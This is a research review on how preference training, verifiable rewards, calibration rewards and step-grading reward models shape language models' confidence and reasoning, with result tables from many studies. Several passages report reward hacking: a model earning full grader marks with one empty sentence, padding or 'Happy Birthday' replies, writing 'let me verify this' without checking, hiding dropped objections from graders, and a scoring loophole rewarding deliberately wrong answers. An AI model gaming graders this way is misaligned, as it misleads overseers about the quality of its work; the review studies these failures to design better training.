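Ordinary PPO lowered Llama 3's calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons across both ways of prompting it, although the paper's text describes the opposite trend. On Mistral 7B with direct answers, the error rose slightly on five of the six datasets. Llama 3's implied confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but its accuracy usually rose more, which explains much of the discrepancy. A claim that RLHF "worsens calibration" may therefore be right that confidence rises but wrong about the measured error.

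The control is the best evidence that the reward model's bias matters. When Llama 3 stated its confidence during training and the uncorrected reward model scored it, Llama 3 claimed almost complete certainty on nearly everything, and its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones at all.

Both repairs reduced the error, and Llama 3's scores on two tests of open-ended chat stayed close to its scores after ordinary PPO. But the repairs mostly lowered confidence overall. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3's direct answers, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.61 after either repair, and on SciQ it was lower than after ordinary PPO. On grade-school mathematics answered without written steps, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time, but its stated confidence was still roughly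 90%.

The formula for PPO-C suggests one reason. The adjustment is linear in *s*, so a model that expects an above-average score gets the most reward by claiming 100%, and one that expects a below-average score gets the most by claiming 0%. Nothing in the formula rewards a model for claiming 60% when 60% is right. PPO-C probably helped because the models started out so overconfident that lowering their confidence in weak answers was an improvement.

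Both methods use raters' preferences to measure how good an answer is, so they could be used on conceptual questions. The model would then learn to be confident in the kind of argument that raters like.

### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

Rewarding a model for agreeing with raters' mistakes might harm its calibration as well as its honesty. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The model received +1 for agreeing with the answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. Sahoo then used 1,000 MMLU questions to compare the trained model with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

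| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreement | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The "collapse" in the title refers to a rise of 0.006, which Sahoo says isn't statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 38% of the time. He also fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. After correction, the agreement-trained model scored 0.042, slightly worse than the fine-tuned copy (0.037) but better than the original (0.060), so this test also showed little sign of lasting damage.

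The null result doesn't show that rewarding sycophancy leaves calibration unharmed, because the experiment was a weak test. Training lasted only 750 steps, and before training the model already corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled prompts. The intervals are wide enough to include an effect several times larger than 0.006. Sahoo also measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, while part of the reward depended on words of certainty, so the model could have learned to sound surer without those probabilities changing. The experiment used no human ratings, and its fixed reward for endorsing errors is much cruder than the mixture of motives behind real preference data.

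### Checkable rewards encourage guessing

In RLVR, a program replaces the human raters, so their dislike of doubt no longer affects the reward. But RLVR encourages guessing, because a right answer usually earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess as a key limitation of RLVR.

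Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what happens to stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from different paragraphs. For a third of the questions they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs, and for another third both, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared RLVR with a method of their own called RLCR, which adds a reward for calibration:

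| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After RLVR, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on HotpotQA and almost 100% elsewhere, so the model's confidence scores were near 100% on everything. Its AUROC was 0.50. Much the same happened to Llama 3 when a biased reward model scored its confidence, except that here a confidence score was neither requested nor rewarded during training. Calibration error still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose so much, but it grew on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

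Neither group trained the same model with RLHF and with RLVR, so we can't tell from their results which does more harm. But the results do show that overconfidence in a model trained with both is not evidence against human feedback in particular. Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, measured the confidence of OpenAI's reasoning models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The average confidence of o1 was 93%, and it answered 8.0% of the questions correctly. The later o3 averaged 55% confidence and answered 20.3% correctly. We can't tell from these figures which part of the training produced this large improvement.

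### Paying for an honest number

A reward can make honesty the best policy if it is a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is the usual choice. As an illustration, take a model that is right with probability 0.6 and states a confidence *c*. If its reward is the negative Brier score, it can expect

$$-0.6\,(1-c)^2 - 0.4\,c^2$$

The slope of this expression is 2(0.6 − *c*), which is zero at *c* = 0.6, so the model does best to state 60%.

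If raters also like confidence, and this adds a bonus of 0.3 times the stated number, the slope becomes 2(0.6 − *c*) + 0.3 and the best statement rises from 60% to 75%. A bonus of *k* per unit of confidence adds *k*/2 to the honest figure, up to a limit of 100%. With *k* = 0.3, the model would claim certainty about everything it had at least an 85% chance of getting right. Ordinary RLHF has no Brier term to counteract the bonus, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the overstatement.

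The negative Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer at 60% expects −0.24. Damani and colleagues close it by adding the ordinary reward for being right. With *o* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, RLCR uses

$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

A model that states its true chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Its best policy is therefore to pick the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly. The 60% answer now gets 0.36 on average, and deliberate nonsense still gets 0. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would fail here. Its average penalty for an honest 60% answer is 0.67, more than the average reward of 0.6 for being right, so nonsense would score higher.

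On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a confidence score, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others. RLCR halved the base model's error on the six unfamiliar datasets, but the resulting error of 0.21 is still large. In a similar experiment in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward on trivia questions reduced the error on such questions from 0.42 to 0.16, but the error on grade-school mathematics went from 0.32 to 0.33. The AUROC on mathematics did improve, from 0.54 to 0.67, which means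 the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its overall level of confidence matched its accuracy no better than before.

All these methods require *o*. *RL-ARC* (2026) again subtracts a Brier score from a reward for matching the known answer, drawing on confidence expressed in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Developers could replace *o* with a rater's verdict, but the model would then learn to predict that verdict. In the earlier example, the model is right half the time, and the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, or 72.5% overall. If the model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would earn the most reward by stating 72.5% confidence. It could also raise its reward by becoming more persuasive, and its stated confidence would rise with the judge's acceptance rate.

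### Confidence when nobody can mark the answer

A program can detect some errors in the probabilities a model gives on conceptual questions. Suppose a model gives 70% to the claim that it is wrong to create a person with a bad life, and in a separate conversation gives 50% to the claim that it isn't wrong. The two should add up to 100%. Lowering each by ten points, to 60% and 40%, reduces the sum of the two squared errors whichever claim is true, from 0.34 to 0.32 if it is the first and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is the second.

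The gain is small, though. The same arithmetic can't show whether 60 and 40 is better than, say, 95 and 5, because both pairs are consistent and which is better depends on the missing answer.

Damani and colleagues ran such a check on factual questions. They sampled several responses to each question, grouped them by answer, averaged the confidence within each group, and added up the averages. Since only one answer could be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the totals for RLCR clustered closely around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals exceeded 1 for both methods, though RLCR's were much closer to 1. Training for accuracy with a proper scoring rule therefore seems to bring some consistency. Nobody in these studies rewarded consistency to see whether calibration improves on questions with known answers, which is the experiment conceptual questions would require.

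A model could easily exploit such a reward by giving 50% to every claim and to its negation. Mixing in checkable questions scored with a proper scoring rule would help, because a model that defaulted to 50% would lose reward on them. But this depends on the habit carrying over from facts to philosophy, and the transfer from trivia to arithmetic was already patchy.

Another approach is to ask for the probability of something researchers can later observe. A model could forecast what share of experts will score an objection above 0.5 after discussing it, and a proper scoring rule could reward the forecast based on the experts' actual scores. This would measure how well the model predicts experts' judgments rather than whether it knows the truth, but it would at least penalise the model for calling an objection decisive when informed people are split. It would take more raters than LMCA has,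 because a single rating per critique can't show whether experts are split.

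## Training experiments: grading the reasoning itself

Most of the training described so far rewarded answers, and any improvement in the reasoning was a side effect. Researchers have also tried grading the reasoning directly, first in mathematics, where a person can mark each line of a solution, and more recently in philosophical arguments.

### Marking the first mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. After removing unreliable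 annotators and ambiguous problems, the researchers had labels for 1,560 solutions.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained faulty reasoning. One such solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct number of face masks. For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them:

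| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
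| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. The human step labels made much less difference, as the process reward model trained on them did about as well as the outcome model in every comparison. The small gaps between the two models are well within the noise, since each reasoning figure comes from 200 solutions. The 4.4% reasoning error rate would be 0.6% if both annotators had to agree on a mistake, and 8.3% if one was enough.

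The outcome model seems to have learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions about individual steps matched the human labels 85% of the time, but the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. A bad step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a bad argument in philosophy can reach a conclusion as easily as a good one.

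The process model's scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest was 2.7%, down from 14.1%.

### Hundreds of thousands of step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but ambiguous or added nothing, and negative otherwise, and they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. They also knew each problem's final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings but would not be available for a conceptual question.

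Most of the solutions the labelers saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each was sure to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Experts rating philosophical critiques could similarly concentrate on critiques that models score too highly.

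The process model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of about 0.90, but lowering one to 0.2 cuts the score to about 0.18. When the process model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions for each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

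The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Step labels still produced clearly better reward models. Uesato and colleagues may have seen little benefit because they had far fewer labels.

These results show that step labels can produce a better reward model for mathematics. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test whether the labels can make a model reason better. The reward model also missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The reward model accepted a solution that counted five ways for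 the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him.

### Why developers turned to automatic checking

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers did not use learned reward models to judge either answers or steps, because they had seen models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds that the team had tried process rewards early on but found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and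 to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

DeepSeek's success shows that step feedback isn't necessary in mathematics, but not that it is worse than grading only the final answer, because there was no matched run with good step labels. Havrilla, Du and colleagues made a closer comparison in an earlier paper, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by giving Llama 2 models extra reward for matching the intermediate steps of a reference solution. Accuracy on grade-school problems was 43% and 50% for the two model sizes, compared with 44% and 51% when only the final answer counted. However, matching a reference is a crude form of step feedback because it gives no credit for valid steps that differ from the reference.

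Researchers also found a way to label steps without people. A model completes a partial solution several times, and if any completion reaches the right answer, the steps so far count as correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of completions needed by testing the solution's midpoint first, then repeating the search in whichever half contains the error. With eight completions per check, a 32-step solution needs about 40 completions instead of 256. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such labels still depend on the final answer, so this method can't label the steps of a philosophical argument.

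Human labels still have one advantage, in training reward models to locate errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares reward models trained on labels from people, from a judge model and from sampled completions. The one trained on human labels was best at locating errors, despite having the least data, but worst at picking the best of eight solutions. The reverse was true of the one trained on completions. This makes sense because completions estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what matters in the picking test. For conceptual questions, locating errors is the more relevant skill.

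However, people and models may not agree on what makes a good step outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports a check of step labels for a system that searches documents to answer questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labels agreed with those of frontier models at 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which made up just a tenth of the sample. Reasoning steps were judged on whether they added "new useful information", which is more like judging an argument than checking arithmetic.

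### Models that learn to please a step grader

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a model trains against a reward model that grades its steps. They first changed solutions, or the questions attached to them, and measured the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased, same meaning | −0.01 | −0.02 |
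| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question attached | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored rephrasing, but neither reliably detected all the logical faults. The paper's text describes Skywork as much better than the other model at detecting an unrelated question, which doesn't match the averages in the paper's table.

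Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model on competition problems, with the step scores as its only reward. When the Qwen reward model supplied the scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to give the same reply every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model checks for mistakes, and this sentence contains none, so it received full marks.

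Training against a smaller Skywork model raised the reward above 0.8, but accuracy never passed about 4%. The language model wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from wording, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest can't reflect much improvement in the mathematics, because nearly all the answers were still wrong.

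This test was harsh because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could hardly ever solve such problems, so it had few legitimate ways to earn more reward. But *Stop Summation* (2025) describes similar failures in other training runs. When the reward added up the scores of all the steps, the model wrote more and more preliminary thinking and avoided solution steps that might be wrong. When a different formula penalised extra steps, it put everything into one very long step. In a third case, it replied "Happy Birthday" or left the answer blank.

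### A judge trained on experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, tests whether training on expert ratings can make a language model a better judge of philosophical arguments. The researchers trained the open model Qwen 3.6-27B on ratings from LMCA, the dataset of critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld's group built.

LMCA normally has a model reason about a critique and then rate it, repeats this several times, and averages the ratings. Training a model to reason this way by imitation would require experts to write out ideal reasoning for every critique, which is much more work than giving a rating. The researchers instead asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning first, and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, if the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of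 40%, the rating is 7.4.

In a small comparison, this shortcut raised the untrained Qwen model's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 with reasoning to 0.108 without it. The increase was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, whose error rose from 0.050 to 0.065.

Training on the average alone would have left a loophole. For a critique that the expert rated 0.5, the model could have put half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers therefore set a target for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If μ is that rating on the digit scale, σ the width of the curve and *p_d* the probability the model gives to digit *d*, this amounts to

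$$q_d \propto e^{-(d-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_d \log p_d$$

A near miss costs much less than a large one, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each split for three passes. All five judges ranked unseen critiques better than the original model did. They closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which could reason before rating, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

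Longer training helped a lot on the one split where the researchers tried it:

| Ranking error on split 4 | Original model | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English critiques | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error with only 262 training critiques. The researchers had set aside some of the original 343 to monitor progress. So few examples probably showed the model how to use what it already knew rather than teaching it philosophy, as the researchers also conclude. This is evidence that a modest number of careful ratings can be valuable, at least for training a judge.

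### Substance, style or one expert's taste

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave 29% of them a score of 0.9 or more, while the trained judge scored none that high. For 42 human-written critiques rated equally low, the share fell from 10% to zero.

The zeros aren't conclusive, because a judge that overrated 5% of such critiques would still have a one-in-twenty chance of overrating none in a sample of 58. The bell-shaped target also discourages extreme scores, and after three passes the judge's ratings still followed the expert's only loosely. The judge may partly have learned to give fewer very high scores regardless of quality. But a general drop in scores wouldn't explain why its ranking of critiques improved, so it must have learned something else too.

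The trained judge may have learned to distrust the fluent, confident style of model-written text. To test this, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. Its ratings hardly changed, and it still did better than the original model. Results were mixed on critiques translated into Mandarin, where the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early, and the longer run on split 4 fits that explanation.

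These tests make it unlikely that the judge had just memorised phrases. They are weaker evidence that it follows the argument, because a rewrite or translation can preserve superficial features such as length, structure, a confident tone or a recurring type of objection. Rewriting also barely changed the original model's ratings, so exact wording can't have been the main reason it overrated bad critiques. A harder test would change the argument and keep the style. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument would work well for this, because their wording is nearly the same but only one is right.

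The original model's mistakes may have another explanation. Cooper's group had used judge models to filter model-written critiques before adding them to the dataset, so the bad critiques that got through may be unusually good at fooling models. That would make the 29% higher than it would be for ordinary bad critiques. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak.

None of the tests can separate good judgment from one expert's taste, because Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA. Taste is probably a smaller problem for worthless critiques, where experts tend to agree, than for those in the middle of the scale. For the critiques with several raters, researchers could check this directly by comparing the judge's ratings with the other experts' ratings before and after training, especially where those experts disagreed with Cooper. If the judge's ratings moved closer to hers but not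 to theirs, it would have learned her taste.

### From a better judge to a better reasoner

The researchers did not train a model against their judge, so the study doesn't show that expert ratings can make a model reason better about philosophy. They call such training the natural next step and expect reward hacking to be a "major challenge".

The judge's main strength, rejecting worthless critiques, could also soon become less useful, because the model being trained may learn to write few of them. Further progress would then depend on telling good critiques from decent ones, where the judge improved less and the experts often disagree.

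The grader's stability under rewriting does little to protect it from being gamed either. The Qwen reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested was just as stable, and the model trained against it still learned to earn full marks with an empty sentence. Rewriting ordinary text tests the grader only on the kind of text it usually sees.

A safer first experiment would follow Lightman and colleagues and use the judge only to choose among a model's outputs. A model would write perhaps sixteen critiques of a new position, the judge would pick one, and experts would compare it with a randomly chosen one without knowing which was which. If the experts didn't prefer the judge's choice, there would be little point in training a model on the judge's scores. If they did, the researchers could train on those scores and have experts rate samples at regular intervals to see when the scores and ratings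 began to diverge.

### Graders with and without a reference answer

Strong language models have worked as graders in training, but mostly on questions that have a correct answer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes three ways of grading. A program checks whatever it can, a reward model compares free-form answers with a reference, and for tasks such as creative writing the reward model sees only the question and the response. DeepSeek trained that reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each score, and says this helps reduce reward hacking. The LMCA judge gives its digit without reasoning, so it may be easier to exploit.

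Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, show how much the quality of the grader can matter even with a reference. At Meta, they trained a small Qwen model on graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. One correct answer can take many forms, so the grader has to decide whether the model's version is equivalent to the reference. To compare graders, the researchers used 168 difficult cases that people had labelled, chosen because a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about them:

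| Grader | Agreement with people on difficult cases | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 13.3 |
| Rule-based checker | 6% | 16.3 |
| Small model fine-tuned as a grader | 83% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 95% | 31.8 |

Training with a grader that agreed with people on 83% of the difficult cases left the model worse than it was before training. The rule-based checker agreed with people on almost none of these cases, yet training with it helped a little. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't guarantee useful training, perhaps because a model easily learns from a grader's consistent mistakes. On another dataset, with mostly numerical answers, all three graders gave similar results.

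Aggarwal and colleagues also tried grading without references. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to reason about a solution before scoring it, then used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They report that this method beat both RLHF and RLVR on mathematics and also did better on open-ended instructions. But the judge had four times as many parameters as the reward model used for RLHF, so its reasoning may not explain the whole advantage. The judge had also learned to grade mathematics from solutions that an even larger model had marked right or wrong, so it depended on questions with definite answers even though it saw no references during the final training.

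They found that the judge must be considerably stronger than the model it trains, and that it should learn from that model's own responses. Developers of the most capable models can't meet the first condition because they have no stronger judge. The second is easier to meet, but it suggests that a judge trained on a fixed set like LMCA would need new expert ratings as the model's critiques changed.

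Many developers give the grader a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as a special case of their method, because a judge that reasons can work out suitable criteria for itself. Rubrics vary in how much of the answer they reveal. An item like "Considers the strongest objection" leaves all the judgment to the grader, while "Points out that the second premise contains the hidden 'ought'" is close to a reference answer and fairly easy to check. But a rubric that specific gives no credit for a good objection it omits, and a model can learn to mention every likely item without developing any of them.

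### The price of grading the thinking

In the early experiments, people graded steps that were part of the answer. Reasoning models write their thinking separately, so developers must decide whether to show it to the grader. A grader that sees the thinking can mark down a lucky guess, but training will then reward thinking that looks good to the grader.

Suppose a grader adds 0.2 to the reward whenever the thinking contains a check, but can't distinguish a real check from an empty one. Writing "let me verify this" then adds 0.2 every time. If a real check corrects the answer in 3% of cases, and a right answer adds 1 to the reward, actually checking adds only another 0.03 on average. Training would therefore reinforce writing the phrase much more strongly than checking the answer.

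Grading can also make the thinking less useful as evidence. A developer may read it to find out whether a model noticed a serious objection and left it out of the answer. If the grader penalises such thoughts, the model may stop writing them down while its answers stay the same. Even without this pressure, the written reasoning need not reflect how the network reached its answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution.

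For these reasons, some developers exclude the thinking from at least part of the grading. In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the summary that followed the thinking, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It applied the safety reward model to both the thinking and the summary, since harmful content could appear in the thinking too. NVIDIA and NAVER also scored mainly or only the final answer.

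DeepSeek did reward one feature of R1's reasoning directly. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A reward for sound reasoning would be far harder to specify, and would leave the model more room to imitate sound reasoning without doing it.

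Hiding a model's thinking from the grader only partly protects it from training pressure, because rewarding the answer still affects the thinking. But on conceptual questions the answer is an argument, so a grader can judge the finished critique, as LMCA's experts do, without seeing the thinking behind it. The developer can then search that ungraded thinking for objections the model considered and dropped.

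## Observations of released models

Tests of released models such as Claude and GPT-5 show how well current systems handle conceptual questions, but they can't isolate the effect of human feedback. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training text, and its mixture of fine-tuning, RLHF, RLVR and AI feedback. If the new model scores higher, any of these changes could be the reason, and one of them may have lowered the score while the others raised it by more.

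Such scores can still be evidence against sweeping claims, such as the claim that preference training always prevents models from judging arguments well. Nearly all the models below went through some form of preference training, so if they judge arguments well, that claim is false. But good scores wouldn't show that preference training produced the skill.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combined three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which they published in August 2026:

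| Test | What the model does | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates critiques, and scores well if its ratings match the experts' | 60% | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that have to be logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

A score of 0 means random guessing. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, an ideal model would score about 91 overall (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Of the models the group had tested by 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Two of the index's six authors work at Anthropic.

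Opus 5's total score implies a minimum for how well it judges arguments. Even with perfect scores on the two smaller tests, it would need 33.6 points from LMCA to reach that total, which requires an LMCA score of 56. Under Epoch AI's definition, that score is a correlation of 0.56 with the experts' ratings. Its actual correlation is probably somewhat higher, but Cooper and colleagues say that even the best models remain well below the ceiling.

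A correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous, because adding 0.2 to every rating leaves it unchanged. The earlier LMCA paper used two other measures, which sometimes rank models differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, with a ranking error of 0.118 against 0.152, but its scores were further from the expert's, with a weighted average gap of 0.375 against 0.312. No part of the index tests calibration in the usual sense.

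ACCoRD comes closest, since it collects probabilities, each from a separate copy of the model. Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index contains 567 of them, all approved by hand.

A model could improve on this test just by giving less varied answers. Suppose its answers average 50% for A and 45% for "A and B", each with a standard deviation of ten points. It will then give "A and B" the higher number about 36% of the time. With the same averages but a standard deviation of two points, it would do so only about 4% of the time. Training against a reward often makes a model's answers less varied, so such training could raise this part of the index without improving the reasoning.

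DTBench covers problems in which a model faces an accurate prediction of its own behaviour or deals with copies of itself. A question might ask what evidential decision theory recommends when two copies must each choose whether to cooperate. The theory recommends cooperating, because one copy's choice is evidence of what the other will do. According to Epoch AI, random guessing gets 40% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, got 98%, so a perfect score would add less than one point to its total on the index.

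Models have come closest to the ceiling on DTBench, the only one of the three tests with an answer key, as Cooper and colleagues' argument about checkable tasks would predict. But DTBench is also the narrowest of the three, which might be enough to explain the difference.

### What the rising scores could mean

Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. So whatever companies are doing to their models has not stopped the models from getting better at judging philosophical arguments.

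Better conceptual reasoning may simply be part of a broader improvement in AI over the same period. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. However, conceptual reasoning doesn't track general ability perfectly, since Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

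The 2025 paper gives a longer view. These are the ranking errors of some of OpenAI's models, on a measure where random guessing gets 0.173:

| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| GPT-4 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| o1 | 0.122 |
| o3 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the first three models were at best a little better than chance. OpenAI had trained them with human feedback, and they were popular as chatbots, but ordinary preference training evidently didn't make them good judges of arguments. Their base models may have been too weak, since training can't bring out a skill the base model lacks.

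### Whether "thinking" helps

The first big improvement in the table came with models trained to think at length before answering. If thinking caused it, turning the thinking off should make a model's ratings worse. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in 2025. In six pairs they switched extended thinking on or off in the same model, and in the other four they compared a reasoning model with a similar ordinary one. Half of the results show the pattern:

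| Model | Ranking error without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Thinking helped in six of the ten pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. On average, it lowered the error by about 0.001. This result led the group to doubt that training on mathematics and code carries over to conceptual questions.

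The small 2026 comparison in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* seems to show the opposite, since reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23% and Qwen 3.6-27B's by 8%. The stronger model may make better use of the extra reasoning. But the comparison gives no margins of error, and for Opus it averaged eight ratings per critique without reasoning and three with it.

The two studies also tested different things. In the 2025 study, the models apparently wrote out their reasoning even with extended thinking switched off. For instance, Claude Opus 4 went through the rubric step by step in its mistaken verdict on the Aunt Dahlia critique. That study therefore tested whether specially trained thinking adds anything to ordinary written reasoning, while the 2026 study compared written reasoning with giving a number immediately. Reasoning could help a model even if the specially trained kind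 is no better than the ordinary kind. Testing one model with no written reasoning, with ordinary written reasoning and with extended thinking would show whether this is the case.

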